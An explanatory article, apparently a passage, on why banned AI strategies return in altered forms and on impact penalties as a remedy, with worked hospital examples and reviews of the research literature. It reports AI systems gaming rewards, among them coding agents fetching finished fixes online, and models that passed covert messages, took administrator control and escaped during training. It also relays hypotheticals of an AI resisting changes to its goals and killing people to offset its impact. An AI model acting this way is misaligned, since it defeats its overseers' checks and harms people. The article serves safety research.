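# Impact Penalties and Mild Optimization as Defenses Against Nearest Unblocked Strategies

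## Why a banned strategy returns in a slightly different form

Designers of AI systems can seldom write down what they want in a form that a machine can maximise, so they use a proxy score, a measurable objective that approximates the real aim. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples such as user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program), which stand in for working code. Training or planning then searches for whatever raises the score. Optimization pressure is how strongly that search favours a plan merely because it scores higher. Where the score differs from the aim, a strong search tends to find a loophole, a harmful plan that scores well because the objective doesn't account for the harm. Researchers call this reward hacking.

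Designers usually respond to a known bad behaviour with a patch, which is a ban or penalty added to the objective to exclude it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on safer training, describes patching as the way developers handle most reward hacking, and points out that it works only where the overseer can detect the bad behaviour. Even then, a patch removes one plan and leaves the search that found it as strong as before. The search moves to the best remaining plan, which is often similar to the banned one and is called the nearest unblocked strategy. Two general remedies, impact penalties and quantilizers, are meant to work without lists of banned plans, and how much they can achieve depends on why the lists fail.

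An imperfect score does not by itself make a search fail. If a score overrates every plan by the same ten points, it still ranks the plans correctly, and selecting harder on it does no damage, as Wahi showed in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Harm comes when the error differs from plan to plan and raises the scores of some bad ones. The system does not need to understand the flaw it exploits, because keeping the high scorers and discarding the rest is enough to select the plans that the score overrates.

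### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in the Arbital entry *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then add computing power, which lets it consider more plans, and the highest-scoring plan becomes giving people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI gives humans heroin. When its range of plans widens slightly more, the highest-scoring plan is to give people cocaine. They penalise all prohibited drugs, and the highest-scoring plan becomes researching a new drug that isn't prohibited.

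Broader bans also fail. After the programmers penalize all forcible drugging by the AI, its top plan is to have an external machine do the drugging, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty on persuasion, the system goes back to the garbage and appears safe. Later it becomes capable enough to stop anyone from editing its goal. Its top plan is now to alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies.

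Let U<sub>i</sub> be the objective in round i and X<sub>i</sub> the best plan the system can reach under it. The programmers dislike X<sub>i</sub>, so they subtract a penalty P<sub>i</sub> to get a new objective, U<sub>i+1</sub> = U<sub>i</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>. Its best plan looks acceptable until the set of available plans grows. Then the new optimum, X<sub>i+1</sub>, differs from X<sub>i</sub> by about as much as it takes to escape P<sub>i</sub>. Every patch in the story worked for a while, so a quiet period after a patch is poor evidence that the objective is sound. Each failure also comes with an increase in the system's ability, so the worst one may come when correction is no longer possible.

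Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. First, the system searches by consequences, or by some other criterion that carries over from a blocked plan to its neighbours, so that whatever made heroin score well makes cocaine score well too. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every neighbouring plan. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, because a designer who wants to keep a program out of the centre can inspect all nine squares and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers have no complete specification of what they value. Chess is far too rich to list, but it fails this third condition because its rules define a win exactly, so nobody needs an endless series of patches to tell a chess program which positions are good.

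That last condition explains why patching feels easier than it is. "Poisonous" is one word, but no short rule separates poisonous molecules from the rest. Because people have the word, they expect the system to generalise from a few examples. If designers could convey everything they mean by "low-value", they could replace all the patches with a single instruction to avoid low-value plans. Yudkowsky concludes that an advanced system should choose from a set of approved strategies rather than from every conceivable strategy not on a blacklist.

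Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the entry that he agreed with most of it but doubted that anyone would build such a system. He thought maximising something subject to an ad hoc penalty looked doomed, so he took the argument as a reason to abandon explicit objectives. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, including agents that act on human approval, would also turn out to maximise something over a rich space. Christiano's prediction now looks too optimistic, because developers routinely train strong models against explicit scores with ad hoc exclusions.

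### A hospital with six plans

In an invented example, an agent must lower a hospital's reported infection rate and has six plans to choose from. A plan's proxy score is how far the reported rate falls, and its true value is what it is worth to patients and staff. Its measured impact is how much change a simple measure registers in the hospital, and its base probability is how likely an ordinary manager would be to choose it.

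| Plan | Proxy score | True value | Measured impact | Base probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Better hand-washing | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0.65 |
| New sterilisers | 75 | 75 | 20 | 0.23 |
| Close the ward | 100 | −100 | 80 | 0.015 |
| Recode infections as something else | 95 | −50 | 5 | 0.004 |
| Hire a contractor who hides cases | 98 | −500 | 2 | 0.001 |

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as true value minus proxy score. The agent has access only to the proxy score. Here the gap is zero for the three harmless plans, −200 for closure, −145 for recoding and −598 for the contractor.

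With no ban in place, a search for the highest score selects closing the ward, because a ward without patients reports no infections. When the designers ban closure, the search selects hiring the contractor instead. The score falls by only two points, but the true value falls from −100 to −500, so the ban has made the outcome five times worse. When the designers also ban the contractor, the search selects recoding infections, which scores 95 points and has a true value of −50. The agent buys sterilisers only after they ban recoding as well.

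The search takes the highest-scoring plan that no ban covers, so its choice stays harmful as long as any uncovered loophole scores above 75, the score of the best honest plan. The designers therefore need one ban for every loophole that scores above 75. The size of a penalty hardly matters, since a 3-point penalty on closure sends the search to the same contractor as a 3-million-point penalty. A better honest plan would help more, because a single ban would be enough if the sterilisers scored 99.

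The replacement for a banned strategy tends to be a similar one, but it isn't always, because the search compares plans by score and doesn't measure how similar they are. Close variants keep turning up because plans that share the feature that earned the score usually earn similar scores. Recoding is close to the contractor plan, for example, since both falsify the count and leave the infections where they are. The earlier step, from closure to the contractor, was between two quite different plans.

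The example hospital is simplified to six plans, and its loopholes run out after three. A real hospital has many plans similar to recoding. Staff could log an infection as present on admission, delay the laboratory test until after discharge, move the patient elsewhere the day before the test, or raise the threshold at which the laboratory reports a positive result. A ban on changing diagnosis codes would not prevent most of these. If each ban uncovers another such plan with a score between 75 and 95, the designers never reach the steriliser plan. They cannot use the score to work out how many more bans they will need, because every loophole scores highly.

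### Loopholes that came back after a fix

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, encountered this pattern in 2026. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run in which the score of the company's Laguna M.1 model rose 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in public software projects. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first in the public ranking, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other tests showed no similar jump.

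The cause was a leak in the task files. Each task gave the agent a project as it stood before the repair, but the files still included the later version history, which contained the repair. The agent searched the history and found the answer. Poolside's engineers deleted the later history, and agents then looked for the same projects on GitHub, the public site that hosts them. The engineers tried blocking GitHub. The block stopped direct look-ups on this family of tests, but it was awkward because the test system itself downloads software from GitHub. Agents then turned to package registries (public stores of finished software), web archives and BitBucket, a rival host.

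Each route is close to the one before it, since in each the agent obtains the finished repair instead of writing one. Yudkowsky's preconditions fit the case well. The reward depended only on the outcome, and nobody can list every copy of a public program on the internet. The line between cheating and honest work was also unclear. On a graphics task from another test, an agent found a small related program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it. Adams and colleagues refuse to dismiss this as cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill. Cutting off all web access would have blocked honest plans as well as dishonest ones.

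Adams and colleagues also tried a more general patch, telling the agent not to cheat by using online solutions or other parts of the project's history. On a checkpoint especially prone to cheating, this instruction measurably reduced the behaviour but did not end it, although a model that understands language might be expected to extend such a ban to similar strategies unprompted. The episode is limited as evidence because some of the attempts failed and the paper does not count how often agents used each route before and after each fix. Agents may therefore have used some of the later routes all along, alongside the easier one.

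Yudkowsky noted that people do something similar under the law. When a profitable practice is banned, the one that replaces it often just evades the letter of the ban. A controlled experiment in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating this cycle of exploit and repair. The researchers rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulated environments, left out the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to score well under the rules. After each round, they turned every successful exploit into a new written rule, and a plan that broke any of these rules received no reward.

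Liu and colleagues ran five of the environments for 100 rounds. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each and kept finding new ones until the end. In the pharmaceutical-patent and credit-card environments, later plans kept the old mechanism and adapted their wording to the new rules. The bans did have some effect, since in four of the five environments the best score came early and later loopholes scored lower. Across all 32 regulations, multiplying the penalty for bad outcomes by up to twenty delayed the first loophole but left the share of historical loopholes that the model rediscovered roughly flat. A language model simulated the institutions and judged the matches, so the results are evidence for the mechanism but don't measure how real regulators would fare.

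Patches can also be so narrow that each variant of a hack needs its own. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors and caught it handing back the reference program in three ways: calling it directly, wrapping a broken attempt so that the reference ran as a fallback, and inheriting from it. They gave zero to any program containing "try" or "except" to block the fallback, and to any containing "pass" to block inheritance, though all three words are common in honest code. They don't report the order in which the variants appeared, so the case shows that a loophole can have many close variants, but not that a hack returned after a fix. They also switched to a more capable base model, reasoning that a model that can't write a correct program can earn points only by hacking. This helped, but the stronger model still rewrote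 only the simple operations and left the hard ones to the reference code, which required another check.

Some researchers defend patching. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues train a coding model for the company Cursor on its users' reactions, and they treat each attempted hack as a bug report. The model had learned to emit a deliberately broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded those examples without penalizing the model. The team began counting those examples as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write, and the team corrected the reward for that too. Patching is a reasonable way to run a product when someone is watching and each mistake does little harm.

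According to Rogero, OpenAI discovered in early July 2026 that models in training had been exploiting an internal software management system for over two months. The models first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon after, they escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

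### Removing the pressure or relocating it

Bans can lower the scores of loopholes without changing the search's goal, which suggests a test for any defence. A defence removes the pressure toward loopholes if the search stops favouring them for their high scores, but only moves that pressure if the search starts favouring plans that the defence mismeasures.

The base probabilities in the hospital table give a standard for judging defences. The three loopholes have a combined probability of 0.02, so an ordinary manager would choose one about one time in fifty, while an unrestrained search chooses one every time. A defence that removed the pressure entirely would lower that rate to 0.02 or less, and keep it there when the designers strengthened the search or new plans became available. Banning the three loopholes lowers the rate to zero for the plans now in the table. But if a seventh plan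 were added with a proxy score of 90, such as delaying laboratory tests until after discharge, the search would choose it at once, because the bans had moved the pressure onto plans they didn't cover.

Defences other than lists of banned strategies can fail in the same way. Any defence that uses a measurement as a stand-in for harm will miss some harmful plans, and a search that takes the measurement into account will favour those plans. Some defences may weaken the preference for loopholes in general while strengthening it for a few.

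The timing of the trial also matters. Wahi separates adaptation to a fixed evaluator from the longer cycle in which designers repair the evaluator and the system adapts to the repair, and warns that a defence against one may not control the other. A ban on closing the ward looks perfect when tested against the plan that prompted it, because the contractor plan appears only when the search runs again with the ban in place.

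## How an impact penalty is built

An impact penalty lowers the proxy score in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, whichever plan it follows, whereas a ban applies only to particular plans. The harmful plans in Yudkowsky's story all end in a world full of drugged people, so a penalty on large changes would lower the score of each one, including variants the programmers never imagined.

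Impact penalties rest on the hope that "change little" is simpler to define than "do no harm", since harm depends on everything people value and change might not. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) contrast their approach with the usual one of adding safety clauses to a goal, such as "don't kill anyone", "don't imprison people" and "don't reduce their liberty", with more clauses as the AI grows more powerful. They would instead keep the goal simple, even dangerously simple, and require the AI to have a low impact. An AI told to make paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world as it was.

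*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives several reasons why impact should be easier to specify than value. People who disagree about whether an event is good often agree that it is large. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Designers can also track things that nobody cares about for their own sake, since anything big enough to make the moon disappear would affect a great deal else. Finally, a measure can safely overestimate impact, because overrating a harmless plan only makes the system somewhat less useful.

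Naiff and Goel argue that the impact measure needs to be accurate mainly for low-impact plans, and that elsewhere it only has to steer the agent back toward them. But a harmful plan counts as low-impact if the measure scores it too low, so this narrower requirement helps only if few harmful plans get low scores.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had begun working on the idea some years earlier. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) starts from the observation that an unrestrained superintelligence makes most other facts about the future irrelevant. For example, who wins the next election hardly matters if an AI is about to fill the universe with paperclips. A world with a reduced-impact AI should resemble the same world without it.

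To quantify this, Armstrong imagines a master AI that writes the source code of a second AI, the disciple. The code travels down a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The master can therefore predict two futures, one in which the code gets through and one in which it is erased. The master's objective rewards paperclips only up to a thousand and subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two predictions.

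Armstrong and Levinstein's version keeps the wire but has no disciple. The signal that switches the AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI maximises U = u − μR, where u is a bounded score for its task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty's weight.

The difficulty is that X and ¬X lead to different worlds in every physical detail. A complete description of a world either includes a running AI or doesn't, so each exact world has a probability of about zero on one side of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein respond by sorting worlds into coarse groups. They choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. V<sub>w</sub> is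 the list of values that these variables take in world w, and worlds with the same list count as the same. One of their definitions of impact is then

R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

R is the largest amount by which the AI's presence shifts the probability of any one combination of readings. Suppose the only variable is whether a hospital ward is open next year. If the probability that it is open is 0.98 without the AI and 0.10 with it, R is 0.88.

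Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes keeps the penalty from counting chaotic effects that the AI can't predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and the voter's mood decides the result. The breakfast changes who governs, but the AI can't predict in which direction, so its probabilities for the two candidates barely move and its measured impact stays low.

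The exact formula matters because irrelevant variables can dilute a penalty based on the largest shift. Adding ten fair coin tosses, all unrelated to the ward, to the list of variables splits each combination of readings into 1,024 equally likely ones. The largest shift for any single combination then falls from 0.88 to less than 0.001, although the ward is just as likely to close. Adding up the shifts over all combinations, as *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests, avoids this dilution. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as only one candidate and say that softer versions could also work. They also propose measuring impact by how much learning that the AI is on would change expected results for a large set of different goals, an idea close to the later attainable utility measure.

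They want so many variables because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains control.

In the discussion beneath the 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected that an AI given a huge penalty over the whole world would exert enormous power to minimise it. Whether this worry applies depends on the baseline. Christiano's reply showed what capping the task score achieves. If the score runs from 0 to some maximum M, and the AI can always do nothing, scoring 0 with no penalty, it never chooses a plan whose measured impact exceeds M divided by the penalty weight, because the penalty would bring that plan's total below zero. With a maximum of 100 and a weight of 2, the AI rejects any plan with a measured impact above 50, however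 well the plan scores and whether or not anyone foresaw it. No list of bans offers this guarantee, but it covers only *measured* impact, so its value depends on how closely the measurement tracks actual impact.

### The general form and its three choices

Later researchers carried the idea into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward at each step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the parts of the penalty so that they could study each on its own. With λ for the penalty weight, the general form is

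adjusted score = proxy score − λ × d(s; b)

where s is the actual state of the world, b is the baseline state and d is the impact measure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that this form covers most of the proposals in the literature. It has lasted: *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes work on side effects as a baseline, often one where the agent takes no action, plus a penalty for deviating from it.

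A designer has to choose b, d and λ. The baseline b could be the world as it was when the agent started, as it would be now if the agent had never acted, or as it would be if the agent had taken the null action (the action that stands for doing nothing) at its latest step. Each baseline can create its own bad incentives, such as to undo useful work or stop other people's changes. The measure d determines which differences count and by how much.

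The weight sets how much the agent is penalized per unit of change. It also has to separate intended effects from side effects, because nothing else in the formula does. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks. An agent crossing a room can break a vase in its way or walk around it, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty is enough to save it, whereas the large reward for the omelette outweighs the same penalty. A ban on all irreversible change would prevent the agent from making the omelette as well as from breaking the vase.

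### Three impact measures

Two of the main measures use the notion of reachability, which is how easily an agent could get from one state to another:

reach(x; y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>N</sup>]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, π is the policy it follows, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and no chance events, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 and a state three steps away has 0.729. An unreachable state has a reachability of 0, and the agent's current state has 1.

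In one example, the world has only two states: a hospital ward is open or closed. Closing the ward takes one step, but nobody can reopen it because the staff leave after it closes. The baseline is the open ward, the agent has closed it, and γ is 0.9.

Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d<sub>UR</sub>(s; b) = 1 − reach(s; b)

The agent cannot reopen the closed ward, so the impact is 1 − 0 = 1. If it could reopen the ward in one step, the impact would be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Since 1 is the maximum, every irreversible change receives the same penalty, and an agent that has permanently closed a ward receives no further penalty for demolishing the hospital.

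Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to make larger losses cost more:

d<sub>RR</sub>(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(reach(b; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the measure compares how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline with how easily the agent can reach it now. It counts any gain as zero and averages the results over all states. In the example, the reachability of the open ward has fallen from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. The reachability of the closed ward has risen from 0.9 to 1, which counts as 0, so the average is 0.5. In a world with more states, demolition would put many more of them out of reach than closure would, and so would receive a larger penalty.

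The third measure replaces states with goals. Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at some goal if it pursued that goal from the present state, and the measure averages how much this has changed over a set of goals G:

d<sub>AU</sub>(s; b) = (1/|G|) Σ<sub>g</sub> |V<sub>g</sub>(b) − V<sub>g</sub>(s)|

V<sub>g</sub>(s) is the highest total reward for goal g that an agent could collect from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. Suppose one goal gives a point for each step the ward is open, and another gives a point for each step the closed ward is free for storage. With γ = 0.9, an agent starting from the open ward could collect 10 points for the first goal (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) or, by closing the ward, 9 points for the second. From the closed ward, it could collect 0 points for the first goal or 10 for the second. Closing the ward therefore changes the two values by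 10 and 1, an average of 5.5. Unlike relative reachability, this measure penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) built a full method on it, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency*.

### The penalty in the hospital

The simple impact measure in the hospital example might count the rooms, staff and equipment that a plan affects. Closing the ward affects many of these, so its impact is 80 points. Hiring the contractor who hides cases affects almost none of them, so its impact is 2. The table shows each plan's adjusted score at λ = 1, first with these impacts and then with corrected ones.

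| Plan | Proxy score | Simple impact | Adjusted score | Corrected impact | Adjusted score after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better hand-washing | 60 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| New sterilisers | 75 | 20 | 55 | 20 | 55 |
| Close the ward | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Recode infections | 95 | 5 | 90 | 60 | 35 |
| Hire the contractor | 98 | 2 | 96 | 90 | 8 |

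With the simple measure, the penalty stops the agent from closing the ward, even though nobody banned closure by name. The contractor then scores highest, with 96 points, just as it ranked highest after the ban on closure.

No value of the weight λ makes the agent choose a good plan, because the contractor has both a higher proxy score and a lower measured impact than hand-washing or sterilisers. Below about 0.026, the penalty is too weak to stop the agent from closing the ward. From there up to 49, the agent chooses the contractor. Above 49, every plan that changes anything has a negative adjusted score, so the agent does nothing. Raising λ even widens the contractor's lead over the best honest plan, from 23 points with no penalty to 41 at λ = 1 and 62 at λ = 3.

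Suppose the designers correct the measure to account for the harm falsified records do in a hospital, where staff can no longer find infected patients, treat them or trace an outbreak. Recoding rises to 60 points and the contractor to 90. At λ = 1 the sterilisers now win with 55, ahead of hand-washing with 50 and recoding with 35. The agent chooses the best plan available, although its search is as strong as before and the designers have banned nothing. An impact penalty can therefore do what its advocates hope if the measure scores the loopholes as large changes. But someone had to work out that falsifying records is a large change, and a designer who knew that could also have banned it. The penalty improves on the ban when the same correction also covers loopholes nobody has thought of yet, such as delaying laboratory tests or transferring patients.

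### Choosing the weight

Even the corrected measure needs a suitable λ. The agent closes the ward when λ is below 0.25, recodes infections between 0.25 and 0.5, buys sterilisers between 0.5 and 1.5, and improves hand-washing between 1.5 and 6. Above 6 it does nothing.

An honest plan beats a loophole when λ is greater than the loophole's extra score divided by its extra impact, which is 20/40, or 0.5, for recoding compared with sterilisers. The honest plan beats doing nothing when λ is less than the plan's score divided by its impact, which is 60/10, or 6, for hand-washing.

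These numbers are meaningful only relative to the units of the impact measure. Closing the ward in the two-state example had an impact of 1, 0.5 or 5.5, depending on the measure, so the same λ would have penalised it eleven times as heavily under one measure as under another. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight generally has to convert units as well as set the level of caution. Turner and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the penalty by the total that the agent could attain across all its goals if it did nothing. In their small grid-shaped test worlds, reaching the target square earns 1 point and ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the scaled penalty is λ and finishing is worth 1 − λ. The agent therefore never finishes if λ is above 1. Side effects appeared when λ was small, so even in these toy worlds λ can be too low as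 well as too high.

Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ expresses how badly the designers think they may have misspecified the reward. They also describe an apparently safe way to set it: start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. This works if a wide range of weights is both safe and useful. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an honest plan scores 0.4, and every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the honest plan's measured impact. The lowest weight that is sure to rule out the catastrophes is then a sixth of the highest weight at which the honest plan still beats doing nothing. A designer who divides λ by less than six each time cannot skip this range. If catastrophic plans had only twice the honest plan's impact, the same calculation would not guarantee that any weight is both safe and useful.

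The band can shrink quickly when the measure is slightly wrong. If the corrected hospital measure gave recoding 16 points instead of 60, only weights between about 5.83 and 6 would select an honest plan. A designer who started at 100 and kept halving the weight would see the agent do nothing at every setting down to 6.25, then falsify the records at 3.125. If the measure gave recoding 15 points, no weight would select an honest plan.

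Armstrong and Levinstein foresaw this, warning that a designer might take a million steps through settings where the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and reach a dangerous setting on the next. Lindner and colleagues add that other common tuning procedures can fail in the same way. Naiff and Goel note that designers may also not recognise the jump, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't. In the hospital, reported infections would fall sharply at the first setting where the agent acts, as they would if the agent were succeeding.

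Experiments on side effects have usually avoided this difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best on a function representing the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not observe. That is a fair way to compare measures in a toy world. On the corrected hospital table, the same eight weights would give an honest plan at 1 and 3, a harmful one at 0.1 and 0.3, and inaction at the other four. Designers would need the column of true values to identify the two good weights, and if they had that column, they would not need a proxy score.

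Current language models also become inactive when the penalty dominates. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained models with penalties for specific forbidden actions, such as destructive commands, instead of for impact in general. When the reward for completing the task was removed and only the penalty remained, task success fell to zero in every run. With both in place on a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the models took about three times as many productive actions. The models rarely solved those tasks under either method, so the result shows less harm without passivity but gives little evidence of how much the penalty would hinder a capable agent.

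Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that a safe range may not exist. If an AI visibly does anything, people will report and discuss it, and the news may affect economic policy or the future of AI research. An AI that can predict this would count nearly every useful act as high-impact. They therefore considered exempting chosen effects from the penalty. For example, the penalty might ignore the contents of one message from the AI, although that message could then be dangerous. In another scheme, two AIs each compute one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each assumes the other is switched off, so each expects the laser to miss and its own output to change almost nothing. Such exemptions allow useful work, but the designers have to specify in advance which large effects they want.

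A recent alternative is to keep adjusting the weight, λ, while the system runs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that attainable utility preservation has no principled way to pick λ for a given safety target. Their rule raises λ after each observed violation and lowers it slightly after each safe action. They prove that the long-run rate of violations then settles at or below a target the user sets. The rule has to allow some violations in order to learn, and someone must be able to observe them. If the hospital's contractor hid every case, the rule would record no violations and lower λ month after month.

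## The choice of baseline: offsetting, interference and delayed harm

An agent can lower its impact penalty by changing less, as its designers intend, or by pushing the world toward the baseline. How much harm the second method does depends on which baseline the designers chose. Researchers have proposed three main baselines, each fixing a fault in the previous one.

### The starting state and the sushi belt

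The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. It works well where only the agent changes anything. Elsewhere, the penalty also covers changes made by people and nature, which gives the agent an incentive to prevent them, a problem researchers call interference. As Turner and colleagues point out, even the moving hands of a clock would count against the agent. In the hospital, patients recover and go home, and an agent penalised for every change since Monday could reduce its penalty by keeping them in bed. Yudkowsky's warning that a heavily penalised AI would exert enormous power to minimise its penalty applies fully here, because the penalty grows as the world changes, even if the agent does nothing.

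Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines in gridworlds, small simulated grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers tested every baseline with every impact measure, kept the best of eight penalty weights for each pair, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 represents the behaviour the designers want and 0 the bad behaviour, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights prevented it.

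In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square toward a hungry person after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Movement is free, and the agent can reach the goal equally fast whether or not it steps onto the belt and pushes the dish off, so both routes earn the same task reward.

With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, because it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, worse than with no penalty. The agent took the sushi away to stop it from being eaten, which would have put every state containing it out of reach. Unreachability passed the test only because the agent could not get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 and had no influence on the agent's behavior.

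*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference exactly. Without the reward for the task, only the part of the objective that discourages side effects remains. If any policy scores better on that part than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the objective creates an incentive to interfere.

Their own objective rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from state A, where the sushi is on the belt, to state B, where it has been eaten, unless the agent intervenes. An agent that keeps the world in A keeps the tasks set in both states achievable. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the world in A earns more reward unless tasks set in B are at least ten times as likely as tasks set in A.

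### The inaction baseline and the returned vase

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with an AI whose start signal never arrives is an early version. In the sushi world, the person eats the dish in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them, and every penalty with this baseline scored close to 1. Adding a baseline to the future-task objective had the same effect, reducing interference from every episode to none. When a small neural network estimated the values, the baseline reduced the interference rate from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

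Krakovna and colleagues also proved in 2020 that, in a deterministic environment, no policy scores higher than doing nothing on this objective once it includes the baseline. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would have remained achievable if the agent had done nothing, so it gets no credit for saving the sushi.

Chance events complicate the comparison. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the accident happen when it is going to happen, and should not break the vase the rest of the time. A baseline that averages over the possibilities would not penalize an agent that kept the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time, because the vase's overall chances would be unchanged. They would therefore compare each run of the world with the same run minus the agent, but it was unclear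 to them how to do this outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues instead recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, so that chaotic effects don't make harmless actions look like large impacts, but they knew of no working version of their proposal.

The inaction baseline also creates a problem called offsetting, which appears even without chance events. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it in the vase world, where a belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, rescuing it counts as a departure, and the agent is penalized at every remaining step. The agent's best plan is therefore to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back so that it breaks.

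Tuning the penalty weight doesn't help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase with 16 steps left, then loses 1 point for each step the world differs from the baseline. If it stands still, it finishes with 50 − 16 = 34 points. If it puts the vase back and the world matches the baseline again after 4 steps, it finishes with 46. With a tenth of the penalty weight, the totals are 48.4 and 49.6. Breaking the vase scores higher at any positive weight, because the agent keeps the reward and loses no extra points by putting the vase back.

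This is consistent with the experimental results from the vase world, where an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both scored 0.

| Baseline | Sushi world (interference) | Vase world (offsetting) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail; unreachability passes | All measures pass |
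| Inaction | All measures pass | Most versions fail; undiscounted, decrease-only versions pass |
| Stepwise inaction | All measures pass | All measures pass |

Some versions of the penalty prevented offsetting even with the inaction baseline. Undiscounted reachability measures only whether the agent can reach a state, however long that takes. An agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back and let it break, so it has lost access to no states. A penalty that counts only losses is therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to offset. Versions that also count gains still led to offsetting, because an intact vase keeps more states reachable than a broken one and the rescue is therefore penalized. A discounted, decrease-only version of attainable utility sometimes prevented offsetting, which the researchers attributed to convergence problems in training.

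A penalty that ignores all reversible changes would also ignore the agent closing a ward for a year, as long as the ward could be reopened. Designers who want such changes to count need a different baseline.

In the vase world, offsetting only wastes the agent's work, since the vase would have broken anyway. In a worse example from Yudkowsky, an AI is asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and its impact measure tracks annual deaths. The cure reduces deaths below the baseline, so the AI kills enough people to restore the baseline number. The total is the same, but different people die, and the AI has killed them. Offsetting is therefore no worse than inaction only if the impact measure distinguishes the original outcome from a substitute that produces the same readings.

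### Stepwise inaction and delayed harm

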